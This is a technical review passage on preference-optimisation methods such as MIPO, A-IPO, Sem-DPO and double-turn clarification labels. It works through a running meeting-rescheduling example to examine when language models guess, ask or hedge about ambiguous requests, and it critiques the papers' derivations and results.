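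When a vague prompt comes on its own, MIPO's reward doesn't settle which reading is right. Suppose the Dana request is one of 1,000 prompts. The reference model gives answer A 50% of the time, gives answer B 30% of the time and asks about the two Dana meetings 20% of the time, and it never gives any of these responses to another prompt. Each response is then 1,000 times as likely after the Dana request as on average across all the prompts, so all three get the same reward and training leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the model instead asks "Which one do you mean?" 20% of the time here, but also after 1% of the other prompts, the ratio falls to about 20 and the question gets a lower reward. The formula therefore implies that MIPO should discourage vague clarifying questions but not specific ones.

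The method is more useful when the user has supplied some context. The chosen response then answers the prompt with the right context, and the rejected one answers it with another user's context or none. The reward becomes log(π_ref(y | x, c) / π_ref(y | x)), which favours responses that the context makes more likely.

Suppose the Dana user wrote on Monday, "I still have slides to finish for tomorrow," and this raised the reference model's probability of moving Tuesday's meeting from 60% to 80% and lowered Thursday's from 40% to 20%. With β = 1, training would raise the 80% to about 91%. With β = 0.1, the trained model would move Tuesday's meeting almost every time. But if the remark had wrongly made the reference model more likely to move Thursday's meeting, training would have strengthened that mistake too. The reward comes entirely from the reference model, so nothing in the data can correct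 the mistake.

Nam and colleagues tested this on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using three datasets in which each prompt comes with a user's context. They compared MIPO with putting the context in the prompt, and a judge model compared the responses with reference answers. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gained the most, with its win rate on one dataset rising from 39% to 75%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, and reinforcement learning that combined a judge's scores with a mutual information reward did better on all three datasets. The MIPO figures come from the best-performing of several ways of choosing rejected responses, which somewhat favours MIPO in these comparisons. In a separate test with a 70-billion-parameter model, four judge models chose MIPO's answers 54–62% of the time.

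In two of the datasets, users had never stated their preferences, so GPT-4o inferred the contexts from the responses users chose and rejected. As with personas, these contexts may not be the users' real reasons for their choices.

Rejected responses worked much better when they answered the same prompt with missing or different context than when they were borrowed from other users' prompts. A pair that differs only in context shows what the context changed, while a model can easily reject an answer about a different topic without considering the user.

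## Adding an inferred intent to the training objective

A model trained on personas still needs someone to supply the persona. In *A-IPO* (Adaptive Intent-driven Preference Optimization), Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) instead use a second model to predict the user's intent from the prompt. They pass the prediction to the language model and add a term to the DPO loss for how similar each response is to the predicted intent. They argue that this term widens the margin between chosen and rejected responses. A-IPO scores better than DPO in their tests, but the mathematics doesn't support their explanation, and one version of the term should move the model in the wrong direction.

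### Predicting the intent

In one example, a user asks which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease. A model that follows majority preferences will probably answer alcohol. But judging by the name, the patient may be Muslim and may not drink, which would make soft drinks a better guess.

In A-IPO, a language model first splits the prompt into sub-questions. The published instructions tell it to pick out three to five key elements (here the drink, the name and the disease) and list eight to ten candidate values for each, such as beer, wine and soft drinks. The model then removes implausible candidates and writes a few reasoning steps and a core intent. The instructions also forbid asserting someone's religion from a name alone, so it's unclear how much weight the clue in the example should get.

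The system then retrieves related passages from Wikipedia, and a fact-checking model keeps only the sentences that it judges to be true. A classifier built on BERT, a small language model often used for labelling text, reads the prompt together with this material. It gives a probability i_k to each of K possible intents, and its loss is

L_i = −(1/K) · Σ_k [ s_k · log i_k + (1 − s_k) · log(1 − i_k) ]

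where s_k is 1 if the training label includes intent k and 0 otherwise. Giving a probability of 0.9 to an intent that is present adds about 0.11 to the sum, while giving it 0.1 adds about 2.30. A table of learned vectors turns the probabilities into an input for the language model.

For the Dana request, the first step could be useful, since "Which meeting?" and "How much later?" are the right sub-questions. The later steps would help much less, because Wikipedia has no information about the user's calendar and the classifier can only choose intents from a fixed list. Such a list can include a religious dietary rule, which many users share, but it won't include moving Tuesday's meeting to 4 pm.

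### Training on a guess about the intent

Nobody observes the true intent I, so the probability of a preference label is an average over the possible intents. A-IPO works with a lower bound on the logarithm of that average:

log p(y_w preferred to y_l | x) ≥ E_q[ log p(y_w preferred to y_l | x, I) ] − KL( q(I | x) ‖ p(I) )

Here q(I | x) is the classifier's prediction, E_q is an average over intents drawn from it, and p(I) is a prior, the distribution over intents assumed before seeing the prompt. The bound holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Training raises the right-hand side, so it favours intents that explain the labels but penalises moving away from the prior. In the experiments the penalty's weight, γ, was 0 or 0.01, so the penalty probably had little effect.

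The two sides are equal only when q matches the probability of each intent once the label is known. But the classifier predicts intent from the prompt alone. If two users send the same Dana message but mean different days, it makes the same prediction for both, so the language model is still trained on contradictory labels, as in ordinary DPO.

A-IPO can therefore help when the prompt contains clues to the intent, but this part of the method can't recover an intent that the prompt leaves completely open. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that the intention module may not generalise well to highly ambiguous or underspecified prompts.

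### Where the similarity term goes

A-IPO modifies the reward as follows:

r′(x, y, I) = r(x, y, I) + λ · sim(y, I)

The number λ sets the strength of the new term, and Wang and colleagues tested values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. They never define the function sim that they used in training.

Write m for the usual DPO margin, with I as an extra input to both models, and g for the similarity gap, sim(y_w, I) − sim(y_l, I). Putting r′ into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a preference probability of σ(m + λg), so the loss for one pair should be −log σ(m + λg). The training objective in the main text is different. Leaving out the KL term, it is

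−log σ(m) − λg

The appendix that derives the objective starts from the right expression, with the whole difference in r′ inside σ, but the next line moves the similarity gap outside σ. The result can't be a probability, since it comes to 1.1 when σ(m) is 0.9 and λg is 0.2. The theorems keep the gap inside σ, so the paper contains two objectives that train the model differently.

With the gap outside, it doesn't affect the language model's training. The two responses in a preference pair are fixed texts, so changing the model's parameters doesn't change how similar they are to a given intent, and the derivative of λg with respect to those parameters is zero. The term could still train the classifier, because a different predicted intent changes g, but according to the description of the experiments, the classifier learns only from its own loss and the KL term.

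Yet removing the similarity term lowered A-IPO's scores. The code may have used the version with the gap inside, or sim may have depended on the language model's own representations, which change during training. The classifier may also have learned from the term. The experimental description lists the similarity term as a separate component of the loss, which fits the version with the gap outside better but doesn't rule out the other.

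When the gap g is inside the sigmoid, it acts as an offset, and the weight on a pair's gradient becomes 1 − σ(m + λg). At the start of training m is 0, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. If λ is 0.5 and g is 0.6, the offset is 0.3, which lowers the initial weight to 0.43 and the loss to 0.55. If g is −0.6, the weight rises to 0.57. Training therefore gives less weight to pairs where the chosen response already looks closer to the intent, and more to pairs where the similarity measure disagrees with the label.

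For the Dana pair, the offset might hardly matter. The two confirmations differ by one word, so a general-purpose similarity measure could easily give a gap of only 0.05. With λ at 0.5, that gap changes the weight from 0.500 to 0.494.

### Does the term widen the margin?

Wang and colleagues prove that if λg is positive, σ(m + λg) is larger than σ(m). This is true, but it shows only that adding a positive number to m gives a larger number. The proof keeps the language model fixed, whereas training with the two losses produces different models.

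Suppose 57% of labels favour the Tuesday reply over the Thursday reply, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.3. Given enough data, ordinary DPO trains the model until m is 0.3. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of Tuesday over Thursday by about 20. If the objective adds an offset of 0.3 to m because the Tuesday reply is more similar to the predicted intent, the total already matches the labels when m is 0. The loss is then lowest when the model keeps the reference model's odds.

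One of the paper's own proofs contains the general result. The model that fits the labels there is the reference model reweighted by exp((r − λ · sim) / β), where r is the reward behind people's choices. For any given r, similarity to the intent counts *against* a response. (When every label agrees, the offset only slows the growth of m.)

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used the same formula to produce this effect deliberately in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, where they wanted to stop DPO from producing overlong answers. They subtracted a penalty of α times the length from the reward and repeated the DPO derivation, which added α|y_w| − α|y_l| inside the sigmoid. On Pythia-2.8B, one of the two models that A-IPO later used, ordinary DPO gave answers about twice as long on average as those in the preference data. With the extra term, lengths stayed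 much closer to those of the supervised model. Since adding the length gap makes answers shorter, adding the similarity gap should make them less similar to the intent.

To encourage a quality, the training objective has to subtract the gap in that quality between the chosen and rejected responses from the difference in their rewards. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives this for a model that should maximise a second reward as well as the one behind the labels. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) also requires a larger likelihood gap when the chosen response is much better than the rejected one, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form, log σ(r_w − r_l − γ₀), with a target margin γ₀. In the 57% example, subtracting 0.3 would require m to reach 0.6, multiplying the odds of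 Tuesday by about 400.

Wang and colleagues also plot the margin during training and find it larger with the similarity term than without it. But they define the margin as the gap in r′, which includes λg. The full method would therefore show a larger margin on pairs with a positive g even if the two language models were identical. A plot of m alone would have tested the claim.

Two further theorems show that conditioning on the intent can't worsen the best achievable fit to the labels. The same is true of conditioning on an irrelevant variable, since a model can ignore it.

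Even with the added term, DPO can also train a model towards a bad response because the other response in the pair is worse, a problem that Wang and colleagues raise. The similarity gap is a difference, so it stays the same when both similarities rise or fall by the same amount.

### What A-IPO achieved on Real-pref

The method may work even if the theory is wrong, so the experiments should be assessed separately. The main dataset, Real-pref, has 7,303 examples covering 231 intents across religion, food, health, regional customs, language and music. For each example, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 an intent and asked it for a question containing clues to that intent, a response that respects it and a response that ignores or contradicts it. Human annotators then checked the data.

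Because the intent came first, nobody had to guess it from the prompt, which avoids disagreement between annotators about what a request means. But the questions are not underspecified as the Dana request is, because GPT-4 had instructions to put the evidence in them. A rejected response that completely ignores the intent is also fairly easy to spot.

The experiments used GPT2-Large, with 774 million parameters, and Pythia-2.8B, both tiny by current standards. The baselines included supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GDPO, which predicts a distribution over groups' beliefs and then answers conditionally on a belief. The main measures were:

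- *win rate*, how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one in the test set;
- *Response-Intention Consistency* (RIC), how often GPT-4 judged that the response expressed the labelled intent;
- *Response Similarity* (RS), the average embedding cosine between the response and the reference text.

All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Method | GPT2-Large: win rate | RIC | RS | Pythia-2.8B: win rate | RIC | RS |
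|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.3 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 29.7 | 7.6 | 35.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.1 | 67.2 | 54.0 | 38.6 | 33.0 | 52.6 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.5 | 54.5 |
| GDPO | 61.8 | 72.9 | 54.6 | 38.9 | 37.2 | 54.7 |
| A-IPO, same average intent for every prompt | 58.4 | 72.2 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 53.8 |
| A-IPO, no similarity term | 62.1 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 54.8 |
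| A-IPO | 68.1 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 41.6 | 53.2 | 55.7 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 24.8 points in win rate and 45.6 in RIC, both measured against base models with no fine-tuning. Compared with DPO, A-IPO gained 9.5 and 9.7 points in win rate on the two models, and 8.7 and 21.7 in RIC.

Even the second win-rate gain probably overstates A-IPO's advantage, because DPO did worse on Pythia than the supervised fine-tuning it is meant to improve on. All the methods used the same training settings, which may not have suited DPO. A-IPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning on Pythia is 3.0 points. With 731 test prompts, differences of up to about five points could be due to chance, if the two results are treated as independent samples.

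The base figure for GPT2-Large is also hard to believe. It is a 2019 model with no training in following instructions, yet in 43% of comparisons the judge rated its answers above ones written by GPT-4 and checked by people. The judge may not have been very good at telling strong answers from weak ones.

The ablations suggest that the predicted intent helps. When every prompt got the same average intent, GPT2-Large's performance dropped to roughly DPO's level. Removing only the similarity term lowered win rate by 6.0 points and RIC by 5.1 on GPT2-Large, and by 1.4 and 13.7 on Pythia. The 13.7-point drop is too large to dismiss as sampling noise in the test set, although it comes from a single reported run. The similarity term seems to have helped, but the argument about margins doesn't explain why.

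### Are the consistency scores independent of the training?

RIC reuses the intent labels from training, though apparently not the similarity function, since GPT-4 makes the judgement. The classifier learned from labels in the same scheme that GPT-4 used to grade the held-out responses, and GPT-4 also wrote the prompts and responses from those labels. DPO trained on the preference pairs alone, so A-IPO had extra information about what the test would measure. A fairer comparison would have added the classifier's predicted intent to DPO's prompts as plain text.

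The RIC judge also sees only the intent and the response, without the user's question, and decides whether the response contains the intent. A response could pass by mentioning a dietary rule while giving poor advice. In the calendar case, "Done: Tuesday's meeting with Dana is now at 4 pm" would pass even if the assistant had changed nothing.

The third measure, the Intention-Consistency Score, is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues define it as how often GPT-4 accepts the classifier's predicted intent as a match for the label. But they also report it for DPO and the base models, which have no classifier, and don't explain where the scored predictions came from.

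Response Similarity (RS) might share an encoder with the training term, but we can't tell without a definition of sim. RS and RIC also don't move together. On Real-pref, A-IPO raised Pythia's RIC by 21.7 points over DPO but its RS by only 1.2. On a second dataset, Attack-pref, GPT2-Large's RS rose from 70.8 to 77.1 while its RIC went from 41.1 to 41.0. Someone who saw only RS would have missed the large change in RIC in the first case and wrongly inferred one in the second.

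Attack-pref instead tests whether a model can ignore a distraction. Each of its 6,758 prompts combines a real question with an irrelevant one, such as whether elephants fly, and the model should answer only the real one. A-IPO did this on 73.5% of prompts with GPT2-Large, compared with 66.8% for DPO, and on 71.6% with Pythia, compared with 41.1% for DPO. This shows some resistance to distraction, but the prompts state the user's real question in full.

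The third dataset, GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, works against the method's stated aim of serving minority preferences. It uses survey questions from the United States and marks the most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. RIC rose by 7.7 points over DPO on GPT2-Large and 13.1 on Pythia, but a higher score largely means a better match with the majority, and someone with a less popular view would count as having the wrong intent.

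### Sem-DPO and drift from the user's prompt

DPO can also weight each preference pair by semantic similarity. Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sem-DPO* for text-to-image generation, where a language model rewrites a short prompt in more detail for an image generator. To make preference pairs, they produced candidate rewrites for 50,000 prompts, generated an image from each rewrite, and used a model of human preferences to pick the winners. A winning image may be beautiful but show something the user didn't ask for.

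Sem-DPO multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

W = exp(−α · d(x, y_w))

where d is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the user's prompt and the chosen rewrite. With α at 8, the value in the main experiments, a distance of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.45 and a distance of 0.3 gives 0.09. The model therefore learns little from a winner that has strayed far from the prompt. The weights are constants, so they can be computed before training, but unlike A-IPO's outside term they do affect the language model, because they multiply its gradient.

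Mohamed and colleagues evaluated the images with the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches the user's prompt. They tested two language models on three datasets. DPO scored below the users' own prompts in all six combinations. Sem-DPO beat DPO in all six, by 2–10% (the abstract gives 8–12%), and beat the users' own prompts in four. Supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage, scored lower than DPO every time, so it may have caused much of the drift. The CLIP score was highest at α = 4. Values of 10 or more made every measure worse, probably because too few pairs still had a useful weight.

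Two automatic scores for human preference also rose, which matters because the CLIP result may be partly circular. Mohamed and colleagues warn that their weights inherit biases from CLIP embeddings, so they seem to have trained and tested with closely related measures.

They also claim a provable limit on drift. The theorem states that the distance from the user's prompt to the image is at most the distance from the prompt to the rewrite plus the distance from the rewrite to the image. This is the triangle inequality, which holds for every rewrite, however bad. It would guarantee a faithful image only if training kept the distance from the prompt to the rewrite small, which the theorem doesn't show.

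Staying close to the prompt preserves the user's words but can't fill in details they left out. If a model rewrites the Dana request as "Move Tuesday's 2 pm meeting with Dana to 4 pm," the added details probably increase the distance from the original, so Sem-DPO would give this correct rewrite a lower weight than a vague paraphrase. The same rewrite with Thursday in place of Tuesday would get almost the same weight as the correct one.

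### Another meaning of "ambiguous"

In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (AAO), Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) call words "ambiguous" if they appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, or have close equivalents in both, so the request itself could be perfectly clear. They worry that DPO's opposing updates on these words interfere with each other.

AAO compares each token with all the tokens in the other response, using the language model's own embeddings, and gives it a similarity score S between 0 and 1. A small network learns two thresholds. Tokens above the higher threshold get a weight of (1 − S)², so an exact match counts for nothing. Tokens below the lower one get 1 + S, and those in between keep a weight of 1. (The printed formula for S would give every token a score of 1, because it rescales each token's similarities separately and then takes the largest. The surrounding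 text describes rescaling across all the tokens, which is presumably what the code does.)

On Llama-3.1-8B without prior instruction tuning, AAO achieved win rates of 40.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 41.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 31.3% and 26.0% for DPO. Both benchmarks use a judge model to compare answers to open-ended prompts. On the instruction-tuned version, the gain over DPO shrank to about half a point on AlpacaEval 2 but was still 13.1 points on Arena-Hard. Random token weights did much worse than AAO's, so the choice of tokens matters. These are good results for general response quality, but AAO does not use the user's request to set the weights.

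In the Dana pair, AAO would rightly ignore the words that the two confirmations share, but it could also nearly ignore the day, which is the only word that separates the right meeting from the wrong one. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are both weekdays, so their embeddings are likely to be similar. If S were 0.8 and fell above the higher threshold, each day's weight would be 0.04. If the same score fell below the lower threshold, the weight would be 1.8.

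## Asking the user or answering several readings

When neither the prompt nor its context gives a clue to a missing detail, the assistant can ask the user, or answer under each reading and let the user pick. Ordinary preference labels do little to encourage asking, as the 60/40 split between Tuesday and Thursday showed. Several research groups have therefore changed the labels to credit a question for what happens after the user replies.

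### Why labels given after one turn favour a guess

An annotator usually sees the conversation so far and two candidate replies, but not what follows. If a user asks to move a meeting with Dana, "Tuesday's meeting with Dana is now at 4 pm" looks like a finished job. "Do you mean Tuesday's meeting or Thursday's?" leaves the task unfinished, and its value depends on the user's answer and what the assistant does with it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often assume one reading of a request.

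If the annotators in the 60/40 example treat any question as an unfinished answer and rank it last, moving Tuesday's meeting has a Borda score of 1.6, moving Thursday's has 1.4 and asking has 0. Asking then ranks below even moving Thursday's meeting, which 60% of users don't want.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that assumes the user wants lower-case text with common words removed. The other asks about such choices first. A judge model that rated only the immediate reply rated the code higher. When the replies were tested by running their code, both scored zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher than the code.

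The evidence that preference training makes models ask less is more mixed. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people in conversations about emotional support, language teaching and charity donations. They gave a model the start of a conversation, had it write the next message, and checked whether that message asked for clarification, asked a follow-up question or acknowledged what the other person had said. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

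They then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with DPO on a synthetic preference dataset called UltraFeedback. The longer the training ran, the less the model's placement of such messages matched people's, with an average correlation of −0.79 between training steps and agreement. The rate of clarification requests was 0.47% before DPO and 0.93% after it, but both figures are too uncertain to show a change in either direction. Follow-up questions, which ask for more information when there is no misunderstanding to clear up, seemed to become rarer, falling from 20% to 16% of messages.

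In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred answers contain a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures count all questions, including offers such as "Would you like an example?", so they are weak evidence about clarifying questions.

Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages, while people did so in 28%. Its agreement with people about when to clarify was slightly worse than chance.

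### Labels that wait for the user's answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi label a question only after the user has answered it and the model has replied again. They call these *double-turn preferences*. The method starts from factual questions for which a dataset lists several acceptable answers, and each distinct answer y_i stands for one simulated user who expected it. For each prompt, the procedure is:

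1. The model produces six clarifying questions, and a second model produces one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a simulator plays every user in turn. It sees the prompt, the question and the answer this user expects, and it writes the user's reply.
3. Another model reads the exchange and gives a final answer ŷ_i.
4. Every candidate gets a score, and the higher-scoring response in each pair becomes the chosen one for DPO. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

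With k users, the scores are

score(question) = (1/k) · Σ_i [ŷ_i = y_i]

score(direct answer ŷ) = (1/k) · Σ_i [ŷ = y_i]

where a bracket is 1 if the two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. The rule about ties discourages pointless questions. If there is only one expected answer and the model already knows it, asking and answering both score 1, so the label favours answering.

The data came from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, and AmbigQA, which adds answers for other readings of the same searches. The test set has 788 clear questions and 1,172 ambiguous ones, which average 3.7 answers each. GPT-4 played the users at test time. An exchange counted as a failure if the clarifying question missed the ambiguity or if GPT-4's reply revealed the answer.

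The table shows F1 out of 100 for each system's answers, measured against the expected ones.

| Method | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with a one-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
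| Asks or answers, supervised fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers, DPO with double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels beat the one-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the gap.

Part of the gain from asking may not come from learning what the user meant, though. On the clear questions, which have only one expected answer, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it always answered and 38.3 when it always asked. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. But the simulated user knows the answer, and its reply can hint at it without stating it. A real person who wants to know who won a match can't give such hints. The Dana user knows which meeting to move, so this objection matters less for such requests.

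The models that could choose between asking and answering asked on 56–61% of questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi counted answering as the correct choice when the question was clear and the model's own answer would have been right. Llama 2 chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for asking at random equally often, 60.1% for prompting a model to reason about ambiguity, and 57.7% for a separately trained classifier. They summarise the improvement over existing methods as 3%.

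The same model matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice and 59.0% for the classifier. It seems to have learned to ask for clarification when a reply would help it find the answer, which is only loosely related to whether people find the wording ambiguous.

### Double-turn labels for the Dana request

If five users send the Dana request, and three mean Tuesday's meeting while two mean Thursday's, moving Tuesday's meeting satisfies three of the five and scores 0.6, while moving Thursday's scores 0.4. Asking which meeting the user means scores 1 if the assistant always acts correctly on the reply.

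The labels no longer contradict each other. Asking now wins every comparison, so DPO trains the model to ask.

This depends on asking a good question. If the assistant asks "Could you give me more details?" and still moves the wrong meeting half the time, asking scores 0.5, which is lower than moving Tuesday's meeting without asking.

The score doesn't penalise asking, however, and the rule about ties helps only when a question brings no benefit. If 99 users in a hundred meant Tuesday, moving Tuesday's meeting would score 0.99 and asking would score 1, so the label would still favour asking. The published experiments are more extreme because they give each distinct answer one simulated user, however rare the answer is, so Tuesday and Thursday would count equally whether the split was 60/40 or 99/1.

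The score also ignores how bad a mistake is, so it favours asking even when a wrong move is so easy to undo that guessing would serve users better. Penalising each question, as Sun and colleagues did for those that took the user effort to answer, would correct the first problem but not this one.

Zhang, Knox and Choi allow only one question, and they use separate models to ask it and to answer afterwards. Merging the two models lowered F1 by about 2 to 4 points.

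### Simulating a longer conversation

One question may not be enough to fill all three gaps in the Dana request. CollabLLM simulates several turns. For each candidate reply, a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation, and the reward is the average score of the conversations that follow. A conversation's score is

task result − cost of length + judge's rating of the interaction

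The task result is measured by comparing the final product with a reference solution. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens the user has to read and write and is capped at 1, and the judge's rating runs from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues rank the candidate replies by this reward to make preference pairs, then run DPO on them. In the online version, the model generates new replies as it trains, and these supply new pairs.

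They trained Llama-3.1-8B on writing, programming and mathematics. For writing, each hidden goal was a published article, which the simulated user knew from a summary. The task result was measured with BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences the finished document shares with the article, and a judge model rated interactivity. All figures below are out of 100. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with the same reward.

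| Model | Writing: BLEU | Writing: interactivity | Programs passing tests | Mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.2 | 46 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Base model, prompted to ask | 35.0 | 62 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78 | 14.0 | 13.0 |

The headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is online DPO's average relative gain over the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8 BLEU points, 2.0 points in programming and 4.0 in mathematics. Interactivity rose much more, but the reward already included a judge's rating of it. PPO had the highest BLEU but lower interactivity than either DPO model, so a more interactive conversation didn't always bring the document closer to the article.

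The user study is better evidence about intent, since people rated documents they had worked on themselves. Wu and colleagues had 201 participants write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% sooner than with the base model. Participants chose from a fixed set of topics, so many may have had only a loose idea of what they wanted. Some complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information they had already given. People took longest with the base model prompted to ask questions, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

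CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the version trained on programming asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the base model, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The test set has 932 clear questions and only 123 ambiguous ones, so about four in five of the trained model's clarifying questions were unnecessary. The proportion was similar for the base model, which asked a third as often.

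### Learning when to ask from examples

Another approach is to train the model on conversations in which people have already decided whether to ask or answer. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with action-based contrastive self-training (ACT). ACT starts with conversations in which every assistant turn either asks for clarification or answers. It uses the original turn as the chosen response. A strong model then writes the rejected response, which does the opposite, such as answering immediately where the original asked a question.

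During training, the model also writes its own reply to each prompt, and a classifier checks whether it asked or answered. If it made the wrong choice, its reply becomes the rejected response. Otherwise, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the chosen response if that answer is close enough to the correct one, and the rejected response if not. The update uses the ordinary DPO loss.

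Chen and colleagues tested ACT with a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial tables and text. In the table, "choice" is the F1 for deciding whether to ask, with asking and not asking weighted equally, and "answer" is a word-overlap F1 for answers given after a clarification.

| Training examples | Choice: fine-tuning | Choice: DPO | Choice: ACT | Answer: fine-tuning | Answer: DPO | Answer: ACT |
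|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 | 49.9 | 39.7 | 57.4 |
| 250 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 56.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 |

With 50 or 100 examples, DPO on the fixed pairs did worse than supervised fine-tuning, so contrasting a question with an answer wasn't enough by itself. With 250 examples, all three methods were about equally good at choosing when to ask and when to answer, and ACT's remaining advantage was mostly in how the model used the user's reply.

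ACT trains a model to copy when the assistants in its data asked questions, without working out whether a question is worth asking. The model learns to ask which Dana meeting to move, or to assume the next one, depending on what those assistants did. This suits a developer who has good examples of the behaviour they want, but the model will also learn any bad habits in the examples.

The mix of examples also matters. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) wrote short conversations that mention several things and end with a question such as "Why can it fly?" If the conversation mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum, "it" could mean the helicopter or the owl. Without the owl, common sense is enough to tell that "it" means the helicopter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1,388 pairs. The rejected responses were Llama's own mistakes, and most of the chosen ones were good replies from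 other models. Apart from 30 general examples, all the training questions were about flying, while the test questions were about other properties, such as being sweet or made of wood.

After training, correct responses to ambiguous test questions rose from 13.46% to 96.45%, but the scoring makes this less impressive than it sounds. A clarifying question always counts as correct, and so does a hedged reply that names at least one of the things mentioned. A plain answer counts only if it covers both things the question could refer to. A model that always replied "Which one do you mean?" would therefore score 100%. The trained model asked a clarifying question in 60% of its replies and hedged in 36%, while plain answers fell from 92% to under 4%.

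A stricter measure counts a reply as correct only if it names both things that fit and nothing else, for example "Do you mean the helicopter or the owl?" By this measure, the model improved from about 4% to 41%. This is still a large gain from so few examples, and it carried over to properties the model hadn't trained on.

When only one thing fitted the request, the trained model was correct about as often as before, but it was much more likely to ask a question or hedge instead of answering plainly. Ellinger and Groh consider plain answers best here and recommend training on more such cases. Only nine of the 1,388 training pairs came from such conversations. A calendar assistant trained on a similar mix might ask "Which meeting?" when the user has only one meeting with Dana.

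### Rewarding the information a question brings

A reward can also depend on how much the user's reply reduces the model's uncertainty. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define it as

R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here G is a written statement of what the user really wants, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the user's answer. The reward is positive if the exchange makes G more probable. If the model doesn't ask, the two terms are equal and the reward is 0. A needless exchange can distract the model and make G less probable, which makes the reward negative.

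If we ignore length and assume the user's reply settles the matter, asking in the 60/40 case gives a reward of log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 when the user means Tuesday and log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 when the user means Thursday, which averages 0.67. With a 99/1 split, the average is only 0.06. So the incentive to ask shrinks as the guess becomes safer, whereas the double-turn label favours asking in both cases. But the average is still positive at 99/1, and the reward doesn't account for how harmful a wrong move would be.

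During training, the simulated user reveals information only when the model asks a specific, relevant question. If it revealed its goal no matter what the model said, every question would look useful.

Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The model watches a separate agent that serves the customers of a shop or an airline in τ-Bench, a test of tool use, and can ask the customer a question after each tool call. They trained it only on shop tasks. They report that it raised task success by an average of 3.7 percentage points across five agents, although the individual results average 3.4. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps. The gain was 5.4 points for the airline and 1.4 for the shop, but there are only 50 airline tasks, so each one is worth two points.

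More questions didn't always help. As the maximum number allowed increased, one agent's success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters in the same role asked 2.7 questions per task and lowered that agent's success rate from 15.4% to 11.9%.

The trained model raised the same agent's success rate to 17.8%. The agent succeeded on 18.0% of tasks when it received the user's full intent at the start. Asking questions therefore helped this agent almost as much as having the full intent, and most of its failures were presumably in execution, which clarifying questions can't fix.

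### Listing the readings with an answer for each

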